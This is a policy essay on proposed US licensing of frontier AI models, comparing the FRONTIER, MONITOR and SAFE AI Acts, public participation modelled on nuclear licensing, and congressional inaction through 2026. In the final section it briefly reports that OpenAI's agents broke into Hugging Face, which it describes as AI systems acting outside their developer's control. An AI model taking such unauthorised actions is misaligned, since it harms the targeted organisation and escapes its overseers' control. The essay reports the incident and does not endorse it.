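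The MONITOR Act would have different consequences because a government official must still approve the release. Private auditors would supply much of the evidence, but the approval would be an agency decision that someone with standing could challenge in court. An objector, perhaps without having read the auditor's report, would need to persuade the official that it was wrong. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would produce agency records from the start. Those records could still be confidential, so outsiders would gain little unless the law also required the agency to publish a summary before it decided.

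### How the bills answer the nine questions

The answers and section numbers for the FRONTIER Act come from the July text. The answers for the other two bills come from the accounts by Hashim and colleagues and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, so a bill marked "not mentioned" may still contain a relevant provision.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What needs permission? | Auditors need a license (3(c)); developers need no routine approval for a release | Release of an advanced model | Models must meet federal standards; the Secretary may block a release |
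| 2. Who decides, and does that body promote the industry? | An Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business (2(21)) | A regulator in the same department | The Commerce Secretary, with CAISI setting some requirements |
| 3. Can the public comment on general rules? | Yes, expressly (3(a)) | Not mentioned; yes by default | Not mentioned; yes by default |
| 4. Must the agency announce each case? | Not among the procedures listed in section 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
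| 5. Is there a public or an applicant's hearing? | Neither is among the procedures listed in section 3 | Not mentioned | "Due process", with no form specified |
| 6. Can outsiders intervene? | Not among the procedures listed in section 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 7. Does the file become public? | Safety frameworks do (4(a)); auditors' reports go to the agency under rules that protect trade secrets (3(c)(5)) | Not mentioned | "Increased transparency", with no mention of test files |
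| 8. Do outside advisers review decisions? | Expert panels advise on auditors' licenses (3(c)(2)(D)) | Private auditors evaluate models | Not mentioned; government staff evaluate models |
| 9. Who may sue over a release? | Not among the procedures listed in section 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; developers are liable for some harm afterward |

### Who would be heard, and when

The FRONTIER Act is unusually clear about public comment on general rules. Section 3(a) requires the agency to make every regulation under the bill through section 553, the ordinary notice and comment procedure. This covers the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors and any increase in the thresholds. The agency would have only 180 days to issue the most important rules, so it might claim good cause for skipping comment, but courts have generally been reluctant to accept a deadline alone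 as good cause.

Those rules would shape many later decisions, so commenting on them could matter a great deal. But since Congress would set no binding safety standards, comments could improve how companies document and check their risks without limiting how dangerous a model may be. The SAFE AI Act offers more to comment on, because the government would write the standards that models must meet. However, if CAISI imposed a growth limit through an order to one company instead of a general rule, the public might not get to comment on it.

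A right to object to a particular release would fit most easily in the MONITOR Act, because its approval requirement already creates a waiting period. The agency could publish a short notice when it receives an application and accept evidence during the audit.

Companies can expect more protection in individual cases. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, and the Senate negotiators' plan would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. These safeguards matter because a wrongful order could cost a company billions of dollars or punish it for its politics. But a company's appeal can correct only a mistaken refusal, as Mowshowitz pointed out about the Center for AI Policy's bill.

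Even the advocacy groups pressing for stronger laws have focused on standards and testing. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and "transparent" evaluations, and urged Congress to preserve stronger state laws. They called these the minimum for any federal framework. Trahan's revised bill would not meet that minimum because it has no binding standards. The groups did not ask in the letter for public hearings on releases or a right to intervene.

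The sponsors have invited comments on their drafts. The Institute for Law & AI describes the June draft as a way to start a conversation and collect reactions from stakeholders. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported it, later credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping to improve the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" and wanted further feedback on their outline.

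This kind of consultation can change more than a comment to an agency can, because the thresholds, the duties and the public's rights are still undecided. The virologist could ask Beyer's office to add a notice period before each release. But members of Congress have no duty to publish the advice they receive or to explain why they rejected it, and companies with lobbyists in Washington can follow up in person. The invitation also ends when the bill passes, and after that she would have only the rights the bill gives her.

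## Arguments for and against public participation in model licensing

Outside groups have pushed harder for information about the government's model reviews than for a role in them. On September 9, 2026, a week before the letter to Senate leaders, 28 organizations asked President Trump to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details of the secret framework for reviewing frontier models. The signers of the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), included Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. They also wanted the framework "developed in a transparent manner", but did not ask for a comment period, a hearing or a right to object to a model's release.

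According to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued the administration earlier that month to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and its legal basis.

In the letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. The "transparent" evaluations they requested might let people read the results but would not let them contribute evidence. The organizations were therefore asking for government standards and independent testing rather than a public role. Putting standards first makes sense, because an objector cannot show that a model falls short of a standard until one exists.

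Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology came closer to asking for public participation. She criticized OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which would have binding requirements change with the technology, for leaving out notice and comment. But her argument was about general rules, not individual releases.

Scholars have applied other parts of drug and nuclear licensing to AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) defends approval regulation, in which a product needs a regulator's clearance, as a particularly promising approach to frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers might submit a safety case, as nuclear plant operators do, before a large training run, and might eventually need approval to begin it. Both ideas would make developers prove that their work is safe, but outsiders benefit from this only if they can see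 at least some of the evidence and respond to it.

### What outsiders might know

A company applying for a license usually knows more about its model than anyone else, but it has a reason to leave things out. *Certified Safe* raises the possibility that a firm seeking approval will falsify its experimental data. Honest companies can miss risks because they don't know which questions to ask. A company can also restrict what outsiders check, as OpenAI reportedly did with the audit of the Hugging Face break-in.

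Some of the missing information is about the organizations a model could affect rather than the model itself. The danger of a model that finds security flaws depends partly on how quickly hospitals and water utilities can fix their software. An engineer at a small utility may know that a control system can't be patched before next year, which the developer and the agency may not have thought to ask about.

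Someone who objects to a license needs evidence, but some of that evidence is dangerous to share. A full report on how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one. Companies also worry about trade secrets, such as training methods that a rival could copy. An agency can show a trade secret to a university scientist who promises not to disclose it, because the harm comes from competitors seeing it, but it should show instructions for a weapon to as few people as possible.

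In nuclear licensing, applicants can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold confidential information from the public, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) explains. Licensing boards can then issue protective orders that let an intervenor's lawyers and experts read some of the withheld material.

OpenAI's blueprint is less strict. Khan points out that it would let the developer write its own safety report and decide what to redact, using categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She proposes that the developer file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone rule on disputed redactions.

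The need for secrecy is a strong reason not to publish raw test results, but an agency could still accept evidence from the public. It could announce that it is reviewing a model and list the types of risk it is testing, without releasing the review file. Outsiders would have to guess what the company had already checked, so the staff would read many letters about problems they already knew of. That seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of occasionally learning about a problem they had missed.

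### Capture and the public record

Khan argues that when an agency can keep changing its standards, whoever knows the technology best can keep influencing them. In AI that is usually the developer. Notice and comment makes such influence harder to hide, because the agency has to answer its critics in public.

The White House framework is an example of what can happen without such a process. Gold reports that officials previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations. The 28 organizations argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI oversight to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation.

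But an open docket can favor the same companies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that repeat players who can pay for technical work dominate notice and comment. One earlier NRC rulemaking fits this description. In *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements*, the NRC gave the public 75 days to comment on changes to its hearing rules. When the period closed in May 2011, the agency had three letters (NRC 2012), including one from an industry organization and one from a public interest group that had already taken part in NRC proceedings.

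In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed only 30 days for comment on the latest overhaul of its hearing rules. It received 33 submissions, according to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, by the investment analyst Gayed (2026). The final rule dropped a plan to make petitioners submit more of their case at the start, and it kept people's right to represent themselves without a lawyer. Gayed thinks the NRC was trying to write a rule that would survive a legal challenge. If so, a few dozen comments can matter even when industry writes many of them, because the agency may have to defend its responses in court.

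Counting comments would be a poor way to measure public opinion, especially now that AI can write thousands of them cheaply. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes using AI to help people write more useful comments. An agency would publish AI-generated explanations based on its research, and an interactive tool would help people contribute what they know from experience. The paper suggests that agencies could build such tools with frontier AI providers. In model licensing, this would create a conflict of interest, because an applicant's own product might explain the application to people who want to oppose it.

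### The claim of people who bear the risk

The third argument for participation is that people should have a say in risks imposed on them, even if they can't tell the agency anything new. If a model makes an engineered pandemic more likely, for example, the people who might catch the disease bear a risk they never agreed to. The former OpenAI researcher William Saunders made a similar point to the Senate in 2024.

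Nuclear law can give special rights to people who live near a plant, but an AI model could affect almost anyone, including people abroad. A rule that admits everyone "affected" would therefore exclude almost no one. And the few people with time to attend a hearing would not represent everyone else.

The NRC's new policy on mandatory hearings shows that a chance to speak can give the public little influence. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Mandates Hearings for All Reactor Licenses*, the hearing takes place about 30 days after the agency accepts an application for review. The public gets up to three hours, with a limit of five minutes per speaker, enough for about 36 speakers. TMIA, a nuclear watchdog group, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* that the hearing now comes before the safety and environmental review exists and leads to no findings or binding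 outcome.

People who would benefit from a model also deserve consideration. A hospital that needs help finding flaws in its software is worse off for every week of delay, and it may not send anyone to the hearing either. Congress can weigh these interests for the whole country when it writes a statute, but it can't consider each model. An official who approves a model could at least publish which risks the agency accepted, why it accepted them and how it answered the main objections. This would help most people more than five minutes to speak at a hearing, because they could hold the government responsible for a decision it had explained.

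### The delay, counted in days

Contested hearings have a bad reputation in the nuclear industry. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) calls the process formalistic, lengthy and costly, and says many of its problems have little to do with material safety or environmental issues. The NRC acknowledges that its hearings have often run well past the 12 to 18 months now allowed for licensing.

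The Commission's forecast, as Gayed reports it, suggests that the objectors are more serious than that. The Commission expects 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests, and expects boards to grant requests in about 60 percent of them. Because a petitioner must show a genuine dispute on a material issue, most of these cases would involve at least one point that a board considered worth hearing.

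Under the new rule, the NRC expects an applicant to spend 3,025 hours on an average contested proceeding, roughly a year and a half of one person's work. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the delay would be a bigger problem.

The government's early access under Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, lasts up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In the most complex nuclear cases, the public has 60 days just to request a hearing. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period for a proposed rule, but a 2011 executive order told agencies to generally allow at least 60 days.

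AI companies can release several models in that time. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. That is one every 12 to 16 days, depending on whether one divides the 49 days by the four releases or the three intervals between them. The last column of the table shows how many models Google would release during each period at that pace.

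| Period | Days | Google releases |
|---|---|---|
| Government access under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 | About 2 |
| Window to request a nuclear hearing, simplest cases | 30 | About 2 |
| Window to request a nuclear hearing, middle track | 45 | 3 to 4 |
| Window to request a nuclear hearing, most complex cases; usual comment period | 60 | 4 to 5 |
| Target for a whole nuclear hearing, simplest cases | 147 to 162 | 9 to 13 |
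| Target for a whole nuclear hearing, most complex cases | 262 | 16 to 21 |

A 60-day window to request a hearing is twice as long as the entire review under the order. The licensing board's ruling on the request would be due no earlier than day 90, and the board would then have another 135 days to decide the dispute. Such a delay matters less for a reactor that will run for decades than for a model, which might be obsolete by the time the board decides.

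These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because reviews can overlap. Google could still release a model about every two weeks, each 60 days late. Some new versions may be too similar to their predecessors to need a separate license. OpenAI's blueprint calls for thresholds that determine when a new version needs another evaluation, but a developer could stay below them by dividing a large advance into several small ones.

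Overlapping reviews would be hardest on the objectors. At the pace Google releases models, the public would have to consider four or five of its applications at once. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, and if all of them released models that quickly, about 20 applications would be under review at a time. A company can assign a team to each of its models, but an advocacy group with two specialists would have to choose which applications to read.

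A much shorter procedure could fit within 30 days. The NRC allows two weeks for written comments after its new early hearings, and an AI agency could use the same period as follows:

1. On day 0, the agency announces that it has received a model and lists the risks it will test for.
2. Through day 14, anyone may submit evidence.
3. By day 21, the developer answers the points that the staff consider serious.
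4. By day 30, an official decides and publishes the reasons, leaving out dangerous details.

If officials needed more time, they could take evidence while trusted partners were using the model, before its general release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent nearly two weeks at that stage. Khan suggests a limited extension for a review that misses its deadline, instead of automatic permission to release the model.

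This schedule would suit someone who already had relevant evidence. It wouldn't give a newcomer time to learn the subject, and nobody outside the review could test the model first. Companies would also object that the announcement told competitors about their plans.

### Designs that could serve both sides

Congress could let the public comment on the safety standards but not on each model, as the FRONTIER Act largely does. Once the standards were in place, the comment period would not delay any releases. Public comment could also have a large effect, because the people who write a test decide what counts as dangerous. Khan warns that a neutral law built on industry's benchmarks amounts to an industry regime. But nobody could use the procedure to report a flaw in a particular model. A virologist might persuade the agency to require tests of whether models help users with pathogens, then find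 that a new model had passed them and was still dangerous.

Public summaries of evaluations would let outsiders see what the reviewers found. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would have to disclose the government's findings and their own responses. If every summary had to cover the same topics in the same detail, readers could compare companies and notice omissions. They would still have to trust the summaries, since they couldn't repeat the tests. They could also do little about a bad result if they learned of it only on the day of release.

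Outside experts with security clearances could read the dangerous results themselves. The public would still lose open debate, because an expert who thought the agency had made a mistake couldn't publicly explain why. The agency might also clear only the experts it found agreeable. Congress could reduce both problems by letting universities or scientific societies nominate the experts, and by allowing each expert to state publicly whether they agree with the agency, without giving reasons.

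An advisory committee could debate at least some of the evidence in public, but its advice would not bind the agency and its reviews would take time. Discouragingly, the NRC announced in November 2026 that it would focus the reviews of its expert reactor safety committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, to help meet its licensing deadlines (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). A similar limit would work badly for AI if each model were only slightly more capable than the last, because the committee might never examine a series of small advances that added up to a large one.

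Licensing developers instead of models would leave enough time for a full hearing. An agency could spend 262 days reviewing a company's license every few years, with intervenors and expert witnesses, while the company kept releasing models under its existing license. California's frontier AI law takes a related approach without requiring a license. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), the law relies on companies to design and disclose their safety practices and empowers government bodies to check their claims. Under either approach, outsiders can challenge a company's general practices but may have no way to stop a company with a good record from releasing a dangerous model.

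If the agency had to approve training runs, the public could comment earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that frontier training runs are long and expensive and follow a lot of planning, so a comment period might fit into the planning without causing delays. But the model wouldn't exist yet, so people could comment only on predictions of what it might do.

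Petitions to reopen an approval would not delay a model's release. They would also let outsiders use the best evidence, since anyone could test the model by then. The NRC already accepts requests from any person to modify, suspend or revoke a license, though the agency decides whether to act on them. A petition about an AI model would need a quick answer. The Bennet–Welch bill gave its commission 180 days to rule on a complaint about a platform's practices, and Google would release 11 to 15 more models in that time at its recent pace.

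The main weakness of petitions is that they can't undo the publication of a model's weights. So it would make sense to rely mostly on petitions for models that a company runs on its own computers, and to take outside evidence before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Developers of open models would then wait longer than their closed competitors, and many have less money to cover the delay.

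## Why Congress has not enacted a licensing law

Neither chamber of Congress has voted on a bill to license frontier models, so no roll call shows who opposed licensing or how close it came to passing. Possible explanations include the Senate's rules, objections to licensing itself, AI companies' change of mind about it, a dispute over state laws and President Trump's opposition. Some of these are weak explanations for Congress's inaction in 2023 and 2024, and others for its inaction in 2026.

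### How far the bills got

Congress came closest to a vote on September 29, 2026, when Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. The bill may not have amounted to licensing, since giving the board access to a model is different from needing its approval. Ted Cruz blocked the request, as he had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in December 2023.

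| Proposal | Date | Furthest point reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act (Bennet–Welch) | May 2023 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (Warren–Graham) | July 2023 | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | An outline, with no licensing bill in that Congress |
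| Center for AI Policy's model bill | April 2024 | No congressional sponsor when released |
| S.5616 (Romney) | December 2024 | Introduced about two weeks before that Congress ended |
| S.2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; sponsors asked for a vote a year later |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Introduced, then revised in November |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | September 2026 | Blocked on the Senate floor |
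| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Introduced |

For most of this period, Congress had no bill to vote on that would license frontier models. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their 2023 outline into a bill, and Romney's bill may have dropped the license his group had proposed in April 2024. The MONITOR Act, which clearly requires approval before release, dates from December 3, 2026.

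### The 60-vote Senate and the committees

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Solender notes, because a minority can otherwise delay a vote indefinitely. No licensing bill has come up for debate, so no minority has had to use this power against one. But the rule affects bills well before debate, because leaders seldom give floor time to a bill that cannot reach 60 votes, and sponsors look for a partner in the other party before drafting one.

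The House has no such rule, but AI bills have stalled there too. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. The House did pass a bill that week on the energy costs of data centers. Its leaders could also have scheduled a frontier AI bill, and a simple majority could have passed it.

Committee boundaries also made agreement harder. Blumenthal and Hawley made their case in a Judiciary subcommittee, but S.2938 went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Cruz was working on a different bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of those talks in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). She opposed a light-touch law and any federal standard that replaced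 stronger state laws with weaker rules. Rivalry over jurisdiction may have played some part, but Cantwell and Cruz also disagreed about what the law should do.

Thune and Klobuchar had already moved a bill on AI innovation and accountability out of committee in the previous Congress, with support from both parties. It was much milder than a licensing law, but it never became law either.

### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

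In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer took charge of AI policy himself. He organized nine private meetings, called AI Insight Forums, in which senators heard from technology executives, researchers and advocates. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had urged him that June to open the meetings to the public. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the secrecy was one reason legislation failed, because neither the press nor the public learned much about the proposals or why they were needed.

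The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024, which Schumer wrote with one other Democrat and two Republicans. Its most prominent recommendation was to increase federal spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year. On safety, the four senators asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before deployment. The senators had already spent most of a year on AI, and the committees had few months left in the session to answer that question.

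Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from talks on AI legislation. Hickok and Rotenberg report this but think the closed meetings also contributed to the failure. The history of licensing gives their argument only limited support, because public hearings can create demand for a law without getting senators to agree on its text. Blumenthal and Hawley held three public hearings in 2023, with a prominent AI executive as a witness, and did not produce a licensing bill.

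The forums probably did more harm by using up time. Public interest was high in 2023, several companies were asking for regulation, and the White House was willing to act. By the time the roadmap appeared, a presidential election was six months away.

### Objections to licensing itself

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known attack on licensing in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that executives who asked for regulation stood to profit from a government-protected cartel that would shut out startups and open-source rivals. Andreessen had a financial interest too, since his firm had invested heavily in AI startups. But Hawley, Marcus and Altman had all raised some form of the same concern that spring.

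Supporters of licensing usually reply that a high threshold exempts small firms, and that a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can manage a license application. This addresses the concern about startups with modest models, but a startup that grows quickly would still have to seek permission just as it begins to compete with OpenAI. Andreessen's theory that a license would mainly protect the largest developers is also hard to reconcile with their later behavior, because they stopped asking for one.

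Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are harder to license. Their developers cannot monitor every user or withdraw a model after release, so a license that requires either would amount to a ban. Supporters of licensing reply that because release is irreversible, developers should take more care beforehand. Both points are right, and Romney's group tried to address them with the license tiers in its framework. A US license also would not bind a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights. Americans could download a model that no American company could lawfully have released, although a regulator could still restrict its commercial use.

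Computing thresholds also go out of date. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this as a reason for vetoing a frontier AI bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. An agency could address this if it had the power to change the threshold. But S.2938 would require Congress to approve any new definition, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the agency raise its thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors set these limits to protect companies from an expanding regulator, but the limits strengthen the objection that thresholds go out of date.

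Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argued more generally for caution in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could each achieve what supporters wanted. A rule may fail to address the harm that inspired it, which they called regulatory mismatch, or it may conflict with other public goals, as when a safety license reduces competition. They doubted that a single new AI agency would help much, because it would overlap with existing regulators. They thought reports of harmful incidents and government-supervised audits were more promising.

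Much of this is persuasive against a license that covers AI in general. It is less persuasive against a license limited to a few models that might help someone make a biological weapon, where the harm is specific and no existing agency reviews the product. The alternatives can fail too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out that auditors paid by AI companies may compete by being lenient. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) also responds to the worry that government lacks the expertise to regulate. It argues that expertise takes years to build and serious national security risks could arrive within two, so the government should start building it before it is needed.

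State legislatures are a useful comparison because most of them can pass a bill by simple majority. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while lighter ones resembling industry practice had become law. New York legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation from their bill after fierce opposition, and California legislators removed a similar one from S.B. 53, the successor to S.B. 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Illinois, however, did enact mandatory audits. The state results suggest that a federal licensing bill would have struggled even without the 60-vote rule, since S.B. 1047 failed even though it did not require a state official's permission to release a model.

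### Altman's reversal and the industry's money

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. In May 2025, he told its Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

His two positions are not quite opposites, because he said in 2023 that existing models did not need a license. But models had become much more capable by 2025, which on his earlier reasoning strengthened the case for licensing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had also released a strong open-weight model that January, President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and OpenAI had far more revenue to lose from a delayed release.

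AI companies were spending more to influence Congress. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and favored one national policy over separate state laws. Two years earlier, Brockman had signed an OpenAI essay calling for inspections and limits on deployment. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

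It is hard to know how this money affected support for licensing because Congress did not vote on it. The money can't explain why licensing failed in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft supported the idea and Leading the Future did not exist. In 2025 and 2026, it may have made members of Congress reluctant to sponsor strict bills. Members have reason to expect more of it. Hashim and colleagues cite reporting that AI money in the 2028 campaign will far exceed what groups spent on the midterms.

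### The fight over state laws

From 2025 onward, Republican leaders and the White House mostly sought a federal law that would override state AI laws. In spring 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Bullock writes that it would have replaced the affected state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill. Another attempt to override state laws, through the annual defense bill, failed late that year.

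Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous, CSIS reports. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would override state laws. The administration still needed Congress for this because an executive order generally can't cancel a state statute.

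Each party therefore needed the other's votes, Republicans to preempt state laws and Democrats to pass federal rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do. Their June 2026 draft combined new federal duties with three years of preemption.

The bargain lost supporters on each side. Bullock called it a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked much of the draft but thought its audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. Labor groups also objected, according to the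 Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Some of the opposition came from the draft's wording, which would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase. Bullock thought safety groups would have supported or at least tolerated replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones. But he expected courts to read the phrase more broadly, so he considered the draft harmful on balance, even though its federal provisions were the best anyone had proposed.

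Three House Republicans joined in releasing the June draft. Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI Act, which leave stronger state laws in place, had one Republican sponsor between them in early December. This drop suggests that preemption mattered a great deal, although other changes to the bills may also have contributed. Sponsors had found no version that kept the support of both the Republicans who wanted uniform rules and the Democrats who wanted to protect the states.

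### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill surprised people who saw Anthropic as the leading AI company most in favor of regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for mandatory safety tests in 2023, and the company still supported letting the government block unsafe models.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard to block a model, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the Department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode,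 an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market.

Outside evaluators would assess the companies but could certify themselves, and the Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. But he thought its rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act.

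After the June export controls and its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved, because requiring the government to persuade a court might protect the company from similar treatment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared unfair enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

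The court procedure would incidentally give the public some access, since federal court cases are normally open and outsiders can ask to file briefs or to intervene. A virologist with evidence about a model's help with pathogens could reach the judge more easily than she could reach an official reviewing a release under Executive Order 14409. But there would be no case, and so no forum for her, unless the Department wanted to stop the model. Even then, the judge could seal the most dangerous evidence.

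The draft came from the company that safety advocates had most expected to support them, so lawmakers who favored a license could no longer cite a leading developer that wanted a strong one.

### Many bills and no vote in September 2026

The disclosure in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face gave Congress a concrete example of AI systems acting outside their developer's control. In the second week of September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten human survival. On September 12 Amodei said the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation in this way.

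Members of Congress responded quickly. Kennedy announced a bill that would require developers to include a way to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted a similar bill that would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Sanders wanted to ban artificial superintelligence, and Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on S.2938. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week.

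By September 29 the main Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said he and Klobuchar did not yet have a bipartisan agreement, so a committee could not take up the bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Support was also harder to concentrate because the various bills addressed different problems. They proposed a shutdown switch, a testing program, a ban and a safety board, and Roll Call found that none had a critical mass of support. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he saw no solution ready for a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly lunch.

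House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed acting at all. He said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. The objection to a moratorium was a poor answer to most of the bills, since few would have imposed one. Companies that fear falling behind their rivals also have a reason not to slow down alone, even when their leaders think everyone should. The House was about to begin a six-week recess lasting until after the election, so Johnson did not have to defeat any bill.

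Trump called the talk of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The June export controls on Anthropic gave the second claim some support. A president who can stop a release by letter has less need of a statute, which would also require him to meet deadlines, give reasons and answer to the courts. Hawley, by contrast, welcomed the government's informal testing but wanted "a little more process" around it to make sure that it continued.

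On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and Johnson had lunch with AI executives at the White House, and the companies signed a statement of voluntary commitments. According to Roll Call, Trump was asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves and answered, "Because they're outstanding people." In the statement, the companies conceded that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time." The statement gave Republicans who were uneasy about AI something to support without voting for regulation.

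Cruz argued on the Senate floor that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and said Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". The complaint about haste was fair, since Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill before it had a number. The complaint about secrecy was less fair, because Cruz had spent weeks negotiating his own bill without publishing a text.

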